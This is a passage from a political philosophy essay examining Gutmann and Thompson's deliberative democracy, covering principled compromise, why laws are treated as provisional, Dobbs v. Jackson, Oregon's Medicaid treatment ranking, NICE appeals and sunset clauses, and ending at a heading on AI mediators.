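Kappel's own example, in which Adele and Betty disagree about abortion, also raises a difficulty. Betty believes that an early fetus has full moral standing, Adele believes that it has none, and both care about women's autonomy and health. If each gives less weight to the belief that divides them, their shared concern for autonomy and health becomes more important, and that concern favours Adele's policy. Kappel doesn't promise that the two will converge, but it is strange for an account of compromise that Betty may have to change her position a great deal and Adele hardly at all.

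May could also say that Adele has not compromised, because she now believes that the middle policy is best. Kappel admits that his account blurs the line between compromise and correction, but he thinks the label matters less than what people should do when they disagree. He discusses an alternative by Fabian Wendt, who distinguishes the policy that would be best if we ignored the controversy around it from the policy that is best all things considered. For Wendt, someone who moves from the first to the second for moral reasons, such as peace or public justification, has made a principled compromise.

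Part of this dispute is therefore about words. Suppose five friends go on holiday together every year, and three always vote for the mountains while two vote for the coast. After a few years the two have a fair complaint, and the three ought to give way sometimes even if nobody threatens to stay at home. May can say that taking turns was the best plan all along, so the three have corrected their position. But the three had a reason to go to the coast only because their friends disagreed, and many people would call giving way for that reason a principled compromise. The example doesn't transfer easily to abortion, because a pro-choice citizen thinks that giving the other side a turn would violate women's rights.

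Other writers disagree about where compromise has special value. Schweitzer's *Principled Compromise in Theorizing about Justice* (2014) defends it for the basic political principles of a constitutional democracy. She argues that citizens should be able to accept their constitutional order for moral reasons, so they should look for terms acceptable to all. Her main example is Betty Friedan, the American feminist, who urged feminists and anti-feminists to modify their rival ideas of justice during the campaign for an Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution. The argument is more convincing for a constitution than for one line in a health budget, which the losers can try to change the following year.

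Kirshner (2018) doubts the comparison with personal compromise that much of this literature relies on. Representatives make the major political decisions, so a compromise in a legislature is not a concession from one citizen to another. This complicates the argument from respect, because if Jane gives up abortion funding to show respect for her opponents, the loss falls on poor women who may never have agreed to the gesture.

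Gutmann and Thompson returned to the subject in *The Spirit of Compromise* (2012), where they paid more attention to how politicians think. A candidate does well with an uncompromising mindset, standing firm on principle and distrusting the other side. To govern, she has to adapt her principles and respect her opponents enough to make a deal with them. Gutmann and Thompson worry that American politicians now campaign all the time and so never adopt the mindset needed to govern. Their model of a successful compromise is the Tax Reform Act of 1986, in which Republicans and Democrats both gave up things they wanted in order to lower tax rates and close loopholes. Politicians who refuse every such deal leave existing law in place, even if they all think it is bad.

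Most of this is a pragmatic argument in May's sense, because it depends on neither party being able to get its way alone. The 1996 book treated respect as a reason to concede something, whereas the later argument values it for making politicians better able to reach a useful bargain. That argument gives Jane little reason to moderate her policy after a landslide, but few real politicians are in her position.

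### How far May's argument reaches

May concludes that Jane has no principled reason to economise on moral disagreement. His argument supports this if economising means changing her policy, because she would then have to accept a law she considers worse. It does not apply if economising means keeping the policy and changing only how she justifies it, because the law stays the same and there is no moral loss of the kind May describes.

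Jane already economises on moral disagreement in this way. Her programme requires the state to be neutral on whether abortion is ethical. She can defend public funding by describing what it means for a poor woman to have a real choice, without telling pro-life citizens that the fetus doesn't matter. Gutmann and Thompson can therefore keep this part of the economy of moral disagreement without refuting May.

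A milder argument can still weaken later claims. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), which the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, the justices derived the right to abortion from a right to privacy. When poor women sought Medicaid funding for abortions in *Harris v. McRae* (1980), the Court answered that freedom from government interference did not entitle them to government money. An argument from women's equality might have alarmed more people in 1973, but it would have given those women a better case for funding.

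Civic integrity imposes another limit. If Jane supports legal abortion only because she thinks an early fetus has no moral standing, she can't hide this and argue from neutrality instead because it sounds more conciliatory. She can sincerely offer the neutral argument if she believes it is sufficient by itself.

She can sometimes also adjust the policy without compromising in May's sense. If she thinks legal limits of twenty-two and twenty-four weeks are equally defensible, she can choose the one her opponents dislike less without accepting a law she thinks is worse.

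## What does it mean to call a decision or a principle provisional?

Gutmann and Thompson call laws, and the principles used to justify them, provisional because they think both should stay open to challenge. If a party passes an abortion law that pro-life citizens oppose, those citizens have to obey it, but they may start campaigning for its repeal the next day. Provisional doesn't mean temporary, since a law may last for centuries if nobody finds a good enough argument against it.

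### Changing minds and changing laws

A philosopher working alone can produce the argument that changes a *morally provisional* decision or principle, but changing a *politically provisional* one takes actual deliberation by citizens and their representatives.

Gutmann and Thompson want laws and principles to be provisional in both senses because they think a philosopher's reasoning alone cannot justify a law to the people who must obey it. Some social-contract theorists ask what people would agree to in an imagined situation. Gutmann and Thompson welcome such reasoning as a contribution to public debate but not as a substitute for it. A principle can be right in general but wrong for a particular case, and how it should apply depends partly on the reasons that citizens and their representatives actually give.

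In a one-party state, lawyers may privately conclude that the censorship law is wrong, but citizens have no way to repeal it. The law is open to moral criticism but is not politically provisional. In another country, two parties that take turns in office might repeal each other's tax laws without ever listening to each other. Those laws change often, but only because a different party takes power, whereas Gutmann and Thompson have in mind change that comes from argument.

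People can also revise a decision without revising the principle behind it. The defenders of NICE's refusal to fund Relenza were ready to reverse it on new evidence, but they would have kept their principle that the health service should protect people's basic life chances. Someone who argued that the service should also pay for comfort would be challenging the principle and the many other decisions that rest on it. It seems reasonable to expect a stronger argument for that, though Gutmann and Thompson set no threshold.

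### Why leave a decision open?

In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Gutmann and Thompson give two reasons for treating decisions as provisional. First, human judgment is fallible, so a decision that looks sound today may look worse in light of later evidence. Second, most political decisions leave some people on the losing side, and they are more likely to accept the result if they have a chance to reverse or modify it.

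Both reasons apply to the town that wanted to close a shopping street on Saturdays. The council may have underestimated how much trade the baker would lose, and a review after a year would let it correct the mistake. The baker may also put up with the closure more willingly if she knows she can raise it again.

But these reasons support different rules about when to reopen a question. If people reopen decisions only because they might have been mistaken, they should wait until they learn something new. The baker may have no new evidence but think the closure was unfair from the start. To keep her cooperation, the council has to give her another hearing anyway.

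The argument about losers is also the less dependable of the two. A small minority that has lost every vote for fifty years has little reason to accept the next defeat, because it is unlikely to win by trying again. Winners can lose confidence too. For example, a café owner on the closed street won't buy outdoor tables if the council may let the cars back in next spring. And the prospect of winning next year doesn't justify this year's rule to someone who thinks it is wrong, so her neighbours still owe her a reason for the rule itself.

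Gutmann and Thompson's more basic argument starts from reciprocity. People who must justify a law to their opponents have to take the opponents' reasons seriously. For at least some range of disputed views, this means admitting that an opponent may turn out to be right. Gutmann and Thompson infer that citizens have a duty to keep testing their own views and to look for forums where others will criticise those views. This duty is demanding enough that a campaigner who speaks only to her own supporters fails to meet it, even if she would listen politely to any critic who turned up.

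### Revising one principle at a time

Gutmann and Thompson argue that a theory can coherently include principles and also allow people to reject them. Citizens can question any one principle, or even several, while they hold the others constant, and can question those others later. If they questioned every principle at once, they would have nothing left to judge by. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath made a similar point about knowledge in general, comparing us to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea and can replace a plank only while standing on the rest.

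Gutmann and Thompson's example is a public official with a history of psychiatric illness. One real case is Thomas Eagleton, a senator from Missouri whom the Democratic Party nominated for vice-president in July 1972. Within two weeks, after reporters had begun investigating, he acknowledged that he had been hospitalized three times between 1960 and 1966 for depression and exhaustion. He soon left the ticket.

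The principle of publicity requires officials to submit their relevant actions to public scrutiny. Accountability also seems to favour disclosure, because a vice-president may have to take over the presidency without warning. But basic liberty protects personal integrity, and a psychiatric record is deeply personal. Citizens who hold basic liberty fixed can ask whether they have understood publicity correctly. They might restrict its application, so that past treatment stays private unless it affects how the official does the job now. Or they might reinterpret its purpose as exposing the reasons for decisions, in which case a psychiatric record is usually irrelevant because it isn't a reason for anything the official has decided.

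Other citizens could instead hold publicity fixed and ask how much privacy basic liberty should give to someone who wants command of nuclear weapons. They might conclude that candidates for such posts must publish their medical records. Both groups would be following the method correctly, so the result depends a good deal on which principle people choose to question, and they will have to argue about that choice too. Gutmann and Thompson have shown that a theory can contain the means of its own revision, but they have given citizens no way other than more argument to tell a good revision from a bad one.

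Gutmann and Thompson count reinterpretation as a kind of revision. They cite Galston's use of reciprocity to defend the *Mozert* parents as an example, whether or not his defence succeeds. They invite similar challenges to other conclusions in their 1996 book. Libertarians may contest their objection to enforcing some surrogacy contracts against the birth mother's will. Egalitarians may contest their view that people who can work should do so instead of receiving welfare, if decent jobs and child care are available. Citizens may even set deliberation aside if public argument shows that deliberation interferes with more important ends.

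### More than an open mind

Gutmann and Thompson think provisionality belongs to their theory and not just to the character of the person who holds it. They think this makes it different from the open-mindedness of the many people who hold firm moral theories but admit they could be wrong. A utilitarian may sincerely say that a good argument would change her mind, but if she comes to believe that equality matters more than total welfare, she has given up utilitarianism. A deliberative democrat can decide that the principle of basic opportunity requires much more or much less than she thought and still be a deliberative democrat.

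This contrast is a little too favourable to deliberative democracy, because it compares utilitarianism's deepest principle with deliberative democracy's less basic ones. Utilitarians also expect to revise some of their principles. John Stuart Mill held only the principle of utility fixed. He treated ordinary moral rules, such as those against lying, as secondary principles that people could improve as they learned more about what makes life go well. Deliberative democrats similarly revise their views about liberty and opportunity while relying on reciprocity.

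The two theories still differ in what they hold fixed. The principle of utility ranks every outcome, so a person who accepts it and knows all the facts has no moral question left to answer. Reciprocity rules out some reasons but leaves many acceptable ones to choose between, as the abortion dispute shows. It therefore leaves citizens more to decide. It also gives them a duty to seek out criticism, which someone who is merely open-minded might not recognise as a duty.

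### What stays fixed

Gutmann and Thompson do not treat everything as provisional. They allow people to reinterpret what reciprocity means and implies, but they reject outright any theory that politics is only a matter of power. They argue that someone who holds such a theory cannot even criticise an unjust distribution of power in terms that fellow citizens have reason to accept.

A cynic with no complaints can ignore this argument, but he is no problem for provisionality, because a provisional principle is open to change in response to arguments and he hasn't offered one. It would make no sense to say that citizens should stop arguing about laws as soon as someone gives them a good enough argument for stopping. To this extent, the exemption follows from the meaning of "provisional".

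It is less clear whether reciprocity itself is provisional. At the end of the French essay, Gutmann and Thompson write that critics could challenge all the principles together, including reciprocity, by proposing another moral basis for judging disagreements. They describe the theory as open to replacement, but in the same conclusion they also describe a firm commitment to reciprocity.

These statements are consistent if the only fixed part is the general demand that those who make a law justify it morally to those it binds. White's standard, that reasonable citizens be sufficiently satisfied with their institutions over time, could then replace the reciprocity test without abandoning that demand. Replacing the test with a theory that requires a ruler only to be right, and not to justify himself to anyone, would abandon it.

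White would still have to win the argument under the theory's existing rules. Gutmann and Thompson say that anyone who contests the theory's constitutional principles must appeal to principles that opponents cannot reasonably reject. Someone who thinks this standard is wrong must satisfy it to replace it, much as a country may be able to abolish its rules for amending the constitution only by following them. This is consistent, but it makes the theory less open to replacement than Gutmann and Thompson suggest.

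In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Gutmann and Thompson write that we do not have to "reargue the question of slavery every generation," because the judgment that slavery is wrong has met the deliberative challenge in the past and there is no reason to think it could not do so again. On this account, the wrongness of slavery is settled but still open to challenge. Similarly, they think Jefferson's self-evident truths deserve that status in politics only if those truths can withstand a public challenge.

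The claim about slavery is historically strained. Americans ended slavery through a civil war, and several defeated southern states ratified the constitutional amendment abolishing it under pressure from Washington. If surviving past debates were enough to close a question, a defender of slavery in 1840 would also have had a fair case for calling the matter closed. His position had survived fifty years of debate in Congress, and the House of Representatives was by then refusing even to consider petitions against slavery.

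Gutmann and Thompson therefore need a condition, unstated in this passage, that a debate settles a question only if the people it binds could take part. The congressional debates fail this condition because the enslaved had no voice in them. With this condition, the exemption for slavery is consistent with the rest of the theory. People can rely on a settled answer for the same reason they rely on any well-tested one, and they have to reconsider it only if someone produces an argument that the earlier debates did not answer.

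Provisionality also gives a separate reason to rule out slavery. Taxpayers can vote to lower a tax that is too high, but a legislature that enslaves people takes away their power to vote, organise or testify against what it has done. A society that wants to be able to correct its mistakes therefore has a strong reason not to make that kind of decision. The same reasoning supports protecting free speech and the right to vote, but it gives less support to protecting liberties that people can lose while keeping their political rights.

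### Schauer's dilemma

In *Talking as a Decision Procedure*, an essay in the 1999 collection on *Democracy and Disagreement*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that Gutmann and Thompson had undermined their own case for deliberation. If he accepts the book's arguments and conclusions, then two professors have reached sound answers about welfare and surrogacy without any actual political deliberation, which makes deliberation seem unnecessary. If he rejects them, he should also reject the book's advice to deliberate.

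Gutmann and Thompson reply that their conclusions are *normative hypotheses*, which citizens ought to accept given certain assumptions about reciprocity. They are normative because a majority cannot refute them just by disagreeing. Support for poor young mothers, for example, might be the best policy even if most Americans opposed it. They are hypotheses because a better argument for a different conclusion in the same circumstances can refute or refine them. Gutmann and Thompson add that such a criticism can succeed only if people submit the rival arguments to actual deliberation, allowing for its imperfections.

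This answers the first half of the dilemma fairly well. A reader persuaded by the welfare chapter is still not entitled to impose its policy, and she hasn't heard from everyone it would affect. The chapter draws on public debate, taking the value of personal responsibility from supporters of work requirements and concern for blameless children from those who wanted to relax them.

Oregon's experience with its list of medical treatments supports the reply. After the public objected to the ranking, the state health commission held community meetings and revised it. According to *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, the discussions also brought out that the scheme rationed care only among the poor, an injustice officials had avoided confronting. When legislators saw which treatments they would have to cut, they found more money for the programme. A philosopher could have noticed the injustice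 on her own, but the commission had not confronted it before the meetings, and her noticing it would not have changed the budget.

The second half of the dilemma is not very strong. Someone can reject the book's view of surrogacy contracts and still accept its case for deliberation, and his disagreement gives him a reason to keep arguing. He would have to reject the book's advice only if he rejected its arguments for deliberation.

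Schauer's objection is stronger if we ask what would count as refuting a normative hypothesis. Suppose citizens debate welfare for ten years, with poor mothers taking a full part, and still reject the policy that Gutmann and Thompson recommend. If Gutmann and Thompson may dismiss the debate as too flawed to count, they can protect any conclusion from refutation. But if they must accept the result, a majority that has debated for long enough can refute them after all.

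They could address this difficulty by saying beforehand what a fair test would require, such as who must be present and what information participants need. An adverse result under those conditions would not prove them wrong, but it should make them less confident and lead them to look for the argument they missed. Scientists treat a surprising experiment roughly this way. Meanwhile, they can still believe that the law is unjust but accept that it is legitimate. In the French essay, Gutmann and Thompson tie legitimacy to appropriate political procedures and say that the degree of moral justification depends largely on how deliberative the process was.

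### When a court withdraws a right

Many people want some rights to be settled, so that they can plan their lives around them without having to win the argument for them again after each election. A theory that makes every principle provisional seems to deny people this security.

*Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) is a hard test. Mississippi had banned most abortions after fifteen weeks of pregnancy, even though *Roe v. Wade* and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) prevented states from banning abortion before a fetus could survive outside the womb. Six justices of the US Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's law, and five of them overruled both precedents. Justice Alito wrote for the majority that the Constitution does not mention abortion and that a right to it has no deep roots in American history. He concluded that elected representatives should decide the question.

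In one respect, *Dobbs* made abortion law more provisional. Under *Roe*, pro-life citizens could argue for a ban on early abortions, but their legislature could not impose one. Gutmann and Thompson criticise theorists who want to leave questions about fundamental values to the courts, and they regard abortion as a deliberative disagreement. They therefore can't condemn *Dobbs* merely because it let legislators reconsider abortion law.

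They have better grounds to ask why the law changed. The three dissenting justices said that nothing had changed except the Court's membership. If so, the Court acted like the parties that repeal each other's tax laws. The majority answered that *Roe* had been badly wrong from the day it was decided, and pointed to *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Court rejected a precedent that had allowed racial segregation for fifty-eight years. This is a serious answer, because treating every long-standing precedent as settled would have preserved segregation. But *Brown* extended equal protection to people who had been denied it, while *Dobbs* withdrew a liberty on which women had relied for forty-nine years.

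Alito's majority opinion gave much weight to the law of 1868, when the states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment and women could not vote. A woman seeking fair terms could reasonably refuse to let that year's legislators determine how much liberty she has now. The majority could reply that it used history only to decide who should make the law, and that today's legislators must give her the moral reasons. Alito noted that women can vote, lobby and run for office.

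In some states, however, legislators did not have to give new reasons. Mississippi had passed a near-total ban in 2007, to take effect if *Roe* was overturned, and it came into force within two weeks of *Dobbs*. In April 2024 Arizona's highest court ruled that prosecutors could enforce a ban dating from 1864, before Arizona was a state or its women could vote. Legislators repealed it within a month, and that November voters put a right to abortion into the state constitution. Arizona's citizens did reconsider the question, but only after the court had revived a law that none of them had helped make.

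People can't use the irreversibility of harm to decide which abortion law should apply while the debate continues, unless they first settle the moral status of the fetus. A supporter of abortion rights might argue that legislatures should need an especially strong reason to withdraw a protection when the harm is irreversible. If a state bans abortion and repeals the ban two years later, a woman who gave birth in between cannot get back what she lost. But pro-life citizens will say that an abortion is irreversible for the fetus.

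Gutmann and Thompson's theory does support a more limited demand. When a court reopens a question it had closed for half a century, legislators owe the people an old statute would bind a new debate and vote before anyone enforces it. Arizona's legislators held theirs late, and Mississippi's let the 2007 law take effect without holding one.

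## How can a binding decision be kept open to revision in practice?

Mississippi's legislators could skip a new debate on abortion because no rule made them hold one. To keep its decisions open to revision, an institution has to settle in advance who may reopen them, when, and on what grounds. Health services have had more practice at this than most institutions, because every year they refuse to pay for some treatments, and new drugs and trials keep changing the case for refusing.

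### Oregon's first list

In 1987 Coby Howard, a seven-year-old in Oregon, needed a bone marrow transplant that the state's Medicaid programme no longer covered. He died that December. The case shocked the state, as Perry and Hotze (2011) recount in *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services*. John Kitzhaber, a state senator and former emergency-room doctor, argued that thousands of poor Oregonians lacked even basic care and that the state should cover them before paying for transplants.

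A 1989 law created a Health Services Commission of eleven members, five of them doctors, to rank treatments by importance. Legislators could not change the ranking, but they decided how much to spend and therefore how far down the list Medicaid would pay.

For its first ranking, the commission used a formula that roughly divided the cost of a treatment by the size of the benefit and the number of years the benefit lasted. It measured benefits through a telephone survey, which the political scientist Jack Nagel (1992) describes in *Combining Deliberation and Fair Representation in Community Health Decisions*. In the survey, 1,001 Oregonians scored thirty-one imaginary states of health from 0, "as bad as death", to 100.

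Invented numbers show how such a formula can go wrong. Suppose capping a tooth costs $40 and improves the patient's health by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 for four years, while removing an inflamed appendix costs $6,000 and improves health by 1 for forty-eight years. The cap costs $100 per unit of benefit and the operation $125, so the cap ranks higher, even though the other patient may die without the operation. In *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, DiPrete and Coffman (2007) conclude from their years on the plan's staff that the formula could measure the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it.

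The commission released this ranking in May 1990 and soon withdrew it. One member said he had looked at the first two pages and thrown it in the trash. In 1991, the commissioners made a second list by sorting 709 pairs of conditions and treatments into seventeen ranked categories, starting with treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery. They went through the list line by line and moved 40 percent of the items up or down by at least fifty places. Legislators agreed to pay for the first 587 and added $33 million to the Medicaid budget.

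Federal officials objected that the telephone survey might have introduced prejudice against disabled people, and the commission had to remove the survey results before the plan could start in 1994. Between 1993 and 1996, the share of Oregonians without insurance fell from 18 to 11 percent. *Retracing the Oregon trail* (Ham, 1998) attributes this fall to both the plan and economic growth.

### What improved the list?

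The commission held its community meetings before it produced its first list, which ranked teeth ahead of appendixes. Nagel dates all forty-seven meetings to early 1990, and Sabik and Lie (2008), in *Priority setting in health care*, a review of eight rationing programmes, also put them before the first ranking. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Gutmann and Thompson credit the better list that replaced it to community meetings that followed the public outcry, but neither of the other accounts mentions a second round of meetings before the replacement.

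The meetings influenced the replacement list. Participants had talked most about prevention and quality of life, and five of the nine highest categories in the new list were for preventive services. But the commissioners' judgment probably mattered more. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *OTA Releases Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992) that the ranking ultimately depended on that judgment, because nobody had enough data to rank all treatments scientifically. DiPrete and Coffman add that the first list conflicted with every commissioner's judgment, so the commissioners might well have dropped it even without a public outcry.

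Gutmann and Thompson's claim that the process led legislators to find more money is better supported. Yet a panel of experts could have produced the same effect by publishing a ranked list and making legislators decide in public how much of it to fund. Perry and Hotze think the plan moved responsibility from obscure Medicaid officials to legislators, whom voters could blame for the next case like Coby Howard's. They also report the view that the plan succeeded more because of a cigarette tax and managed care than because of the list. The Oregon case is therefore better evidence for publicity than for community deliberation.

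The meetings also drew an unrepresentative group. Of the 1,048 people who attended, 69 percent worked in health or mental health care, and only 4.4 percent were on Medicaid. Gutmann and Thompson acknowledge this gap and say that the continuing process exposed it. The president of the group that ran the meetings told Congress that people raised much the same values at meetings where more poor people were present. Nagel replies that Medicaid recipients made up at most 14.3 percent of attendees in any county, so the comparison doesn't prove much.

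Nagel would select participants to represent the population and pay them for their time. He would also hold separate small groups for Medicaid recipients and for the uninsured, because people of lower status have less influence in mixed groups. The commission could have shown these groups the finished list before legislators voted on it, so that the people with most at stake could object while the decision was still easy to change.

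### Accountability for reasonableness

The philosopher Norman Daniels raised questions of justice about the Oregon plan at a conference in 1992. He and the psychiatrist James Sabin later asked, more generally, what would make a refusal of treatment legitimate to a patient who thinks it is wrong. From 1997 onwards they developed an answer called *accountability for reasonableness*, which has four conditions.

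- **Publicity.** The body that decides must publish its decisions about coverage and the reasons for them.
- **Relevance.** Fair-minded people who want mutually justifiable terms must be able to accept the reasons as relevant to meeting varied health needs with limited money.
- **Revision and appeals.** People must be able to challenge a decision, and the body must be able to change it in response to new evidence or arguments.
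- **Enforcement.** A regulator, or the body itself, must make sure that it meets the other three conditions.

The relevance condition is close to Gutmann and Thompson's reciprocity, but Daniels and Sabin meant it for private insurers as well as governments. An insurer's customers don't vote on what it covers, and the original framework doesn't require insurers to include them in the decision. This makes the right to challenge the decision afterwards much more important.

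NICE, the British body that refused to recommend Relenza in 1999, endorsed the framework by name in 2008. Organisations that take part in an appraisal, such as drug companies and patient groups, have fifteen working days to appeal after they receive the final draft. According to NICE's *Changes to appeal period for technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeals*, an appellant may argue that NICE acted unfairly, that it exceeded its powers, or that its recommendation is unreasonable given the evidence submitted. NICE can dismiss an appeal as "not valid" if the appeal letter gives too little support for it. If the panel upholds any point, the committee normally has to meet again to consider it.

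Organisations use this right fairly often. Between 2000 and 2010, 29 percent of appraisals led to a published appeal, and panels upheld 41 percent of those, according to *A Review of the NICE Appeals Process*. *The Second Coming of the Nice Appeal Process?* extends the count to December 2020, for a total of 114 appeals. Appraisals of a single drug or device, which had become the most common kind, led to 463 published decisions and 50 appeals.

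A successful appeal doesn't always get patients the treatment. In 39 of the more recent cases with public information, panels upheld 38 percent of the appeals, and 46 percent of those led to a substantively better recommendation. Roughly one appeal in six therefore changed what patients could get. The others may still have been worth making if the committee gave a proper reason the second time, but that would probably be little comfort to a patient who needed the drug.

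Courts provide some of the enforcement. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that NICE had treated the maker of an Alzheimer's drug unfairly by giving it a version of the cost model that it could read but not run. The company's experts therefore couldn't change the model's assumptions to find out how much the conclusion depended on them.

NICE's appeals don't cover every kind of revision that Daniels and Sabin want. An appeal panel looks at the evidence already submitted, so a company can't win by producing a new trial. New evidence needs a fresh appraisal, which is how NICE changed its mind about Relenza. In November 2000, after considering further trial data, it recommended the drug for adults at high risk of complications when flu was circulating.

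### Who has to act

An appeal is one of several ways to keep a decision open to revision. The main ones differ in what happens if nobody does anything, which determines who has to act to get a different result.

| Device | If nobody acts | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date | The law lapses | Supporters must win a new vote to keep it |
| Fixed review date | The decision stands | The reviewing body must look again, but critics still have to persuade it |
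| Appeal on the original evidence | The decision stands | The appellant must find a fault in how the body decided |
| Appeal on new evidence | The decision stands | The challenger must produce the evidence |
| Recorded dissent | The decision stands | A later challenger must start a new case, with some of the argument already written |

Sunset clauses put the burden on people who want to keep a law, so they seem the strongest device, but legislators often renew temporary laws without much reconsideration. In October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act and set sixteen of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. In Britain, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the 1974 Birmingham pub bombings. The Act lasted in successive versions until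 a permanent law replaced it in 2000.

A sunset clause worked better for one of the two American powers that remained temporary. The National Security Agency had relied on that power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, as Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed in 2013. When the power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The deadline gave critics a vote that party leaders could not easily avoid, but the critics probably would have lost it without Snowden's disclosures.

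Legislators can also let a law lapse without deliberating. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in September 2004, after ten years, and the House of Representatives never voted on renewing it. Opponents of the ban did not have to persuade a majority that it had failed. Under a sunset clause, inaction benefits the law's opponents, who may then prefer to avoid a debate.

American states tried sunset clauses on a larger scale. Colorado passed a law in 1976 that set expiry dates for government agencies, and about three dozen states soon had similar laws. Many later suspended or repealed them because the reviews took a lot of staff time and seldom closed an important agency. Oregon's health plan also depended on temporary federal permission. The state asked to use its list in every waiver request from 1994, and federal officials agreed until 2022, according to the Oregon Health Authority's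 *Benefit Update Project Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). They then told the state to stop using the list by January 2027.

Regular reviews seem to work well for technical corrections. The Oregon commission revised its list every two years and moved cochlear implants up when better evidence about their results appeared. In 2006 it re-ranked everything, giving more weight to prevention and managing chronic disease. DiPrete and Coffman still expected the set of treatments Medicaid refused to stay "virtually unchanged" at the same level of funding. This could mean that the earlier lists were about right, or that reviewers who start from an existing list tend to end near it. Finding out which would require a second group to rank the treatments without seeing the first list.

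Recorded dissent is the weakest device in the short run. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented alone in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), when the US Supreme Court approved racial segregation on trains. His opinion gave later lawyers an argument that a member of the Court had already accepted, but the Court did not reject segregation in schools until *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954). Recorded dissent also works only if people are willing to dissent, and Federal Reserve governors almost stopped dissenting once they knew that outsiders would read their words.

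A body can combine these devices, and probably should when a decision's effects are uncertain. It could set a review date, state beforehand what evidence would change its mind, and publish any dissent so that reviewers know where to look first. It should reserve sunset clauses for emergency powers and other laws that would do serious harm if legislators forgot about them. If a ban on child labour had an expiry date, employers could try to end it by blocking the vote each time it came up for renewal.

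### Irreversible harm and reliance

After Coby Howard died in December 1987, no appeal could have helped him, just as no later criticism of the war could help the people killed in Iraq. Institutions therefore need to take more care before making a decision that nobody can undo.

Delaying a decision is not always safer than making it. Organisations appeal against NICE's final drafts before it publishes the guidance, so patients who would benefit from a favourable recommendation have to wait while a company argues for a broader one, and some may get worse in the meantime. An institution therefore has to compare the irreversible harm that acting could cause with the irreversible harm of waiting. Paying for a treatment temporarily, while researchers collect better evidence, can reduce both.

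Temporary funding is hard to withdraw once patients rely on it. *Necessity under construction* describes how a Dutch committee reconsidered eculizumab, a drug for two rare blood disorders, after four years of provisional coverage. For one of the disorders, officials judged the drug very poor value against a benchmark of €80,000 for each year of healthy life gained. At the meeting, a patient's mother spoke, and a long silence followed. The decision was still formally open to revision, but the committee now had to consider taking the drug from people who were already receiving it.

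They could have let existing patients keep the drug and refused it to new ones. This would protect patients who had come to rely on it, but two people with the same illness would get different treatment because one fell ill earlier. That seems acceptable for a limited time, since losing a treatment you have organised your life around is usually worse than never having had it. It is harder to defend permanently, because reliance is a better reason to give people notice and help them adjust than to keep a mistaken policy for ever.

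The end of Oregon's list raises a milder version of the problem. COHO's *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon's Prioritized List* (2025) reports complaints that officials did not understand how the system worked and had not properly estimated the effects of abandoning it. Health plans and doctors have built their routines around the list for three decades. But patients also have an interest in the change. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project* promises that they will keep every service they have now and gain coverage for more conditions, such as fibromyalgia. If that promise holds, the plans' and doctors' reliance on the list justifies little more than the years of notice they received.

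### Who gets to reopen a question

People with money and staff can use any right of appeal more easily than people without them. NICE allows fifteen working days to appeal, which is long enough for a drug company's lawyers, but a small charity may struggle to write a valid appeal in that time. Patients who would lose if NICE spent its limited money on someone else's drug may not know that an appeal is under way. In Oregon, mental health workers attended the community meetings in large numbers, and the commission then recommended giving them seats and adding their services to the list. Their case may have been good, but other groups with equally good cases had nobody to send to the meetings.

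An institution can limit repeated challenges by asking challengers for new evidence, a new argument, or proof that the original process left out someone affected. The third ground matters most for the poor. Medicaid recipients in 1991 might have had no new medical evidence, but they could fairly have said that hardly anyone had asked them. Without that ground, a rule against repeated challenges would mostly protect decisions made by the people who took part the first time.

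Making it easy to revise a decision can also hurt people with little power. Perry and Hotze think the Oregon plan's founders probably did not foresee how readily later legislators would cut services when money was short. In 1992, the Office of Technology Assessment had worried that the plan guaranteed no minimum set of benefits. Federal officials came to share some of this concern. Since 2012 they have not let the state move the funding line if that would reduce benefits, and the line has not moved.

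Such a floor fits Gutmann and Thompson's principle of basic opportunity, but it can shift cuts elsewhere. The founders had wanted the state to save money by covering fewer treatments, never fewer people. DiPrete and Coffman write that federal reluctance to let Oregon cut treatments forced it to change who was eligible and what it paid providers. In 2003 the state raised premiums and other charges for many of the people it had newly insured, and enrolment in that part of the plan fell from 104,000 to 49,000. Federal officials had made it hard to revise which treatments were covered, and the change legislators made instead did at least as much harm as cutting treatments would have.

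### Do losers accept what they may later reverse?

Gutmann and Thompson cite no evidence in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* for their claim that losers accept a result more readily if they have a chance to reverse it later. Some psychological experiments suggest the opposite. Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert (2002) let photography students keep one of two prints they had made. Students who could still swap their print liked it less than students whose choice was final.

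Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons (2012) told some people that a lower speed limit would definitely come into force and others that it probably would. Relative to a comparison group, people who thought the law was certain viewed it more favourably, and people who thought it might still fail viewed it less favourably. People seem to look for a rule's good points when they can't escape it, but to keep thinking about what they would lose when they might still escape it.

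These experiments don't refute Gutmann and Thompson. A speed limit is a small matter compared with abortion, and people who find it easier to live with a law because they feel helpless have not accepted it in the sense Gutmann and Thompson care about. Someone may also dislike a law more because she can still fight it, yet obey it while challenging it through the courts and elections. Election losers in stable democracies behave roughly this way, but they may do so out of habit or respect for the constitution, so their behaviour does not show how much the chance to win next time matters.

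Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) ran a large number of experiments on why people accept decisions by public authorities. Fair procedures helped, but whether people got the outcome they wanted mattered far more. A right of appeal is therefore unlikely to reconcile many patients to a refusal, and NICE would be unwise to judge its appeals by how satisfied the losers are. A better reason to hear appeals is that panels have found fault with NICE's work in about two-fifths of the appeals they published.

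## What do existing AI mediators do with people's reasons?

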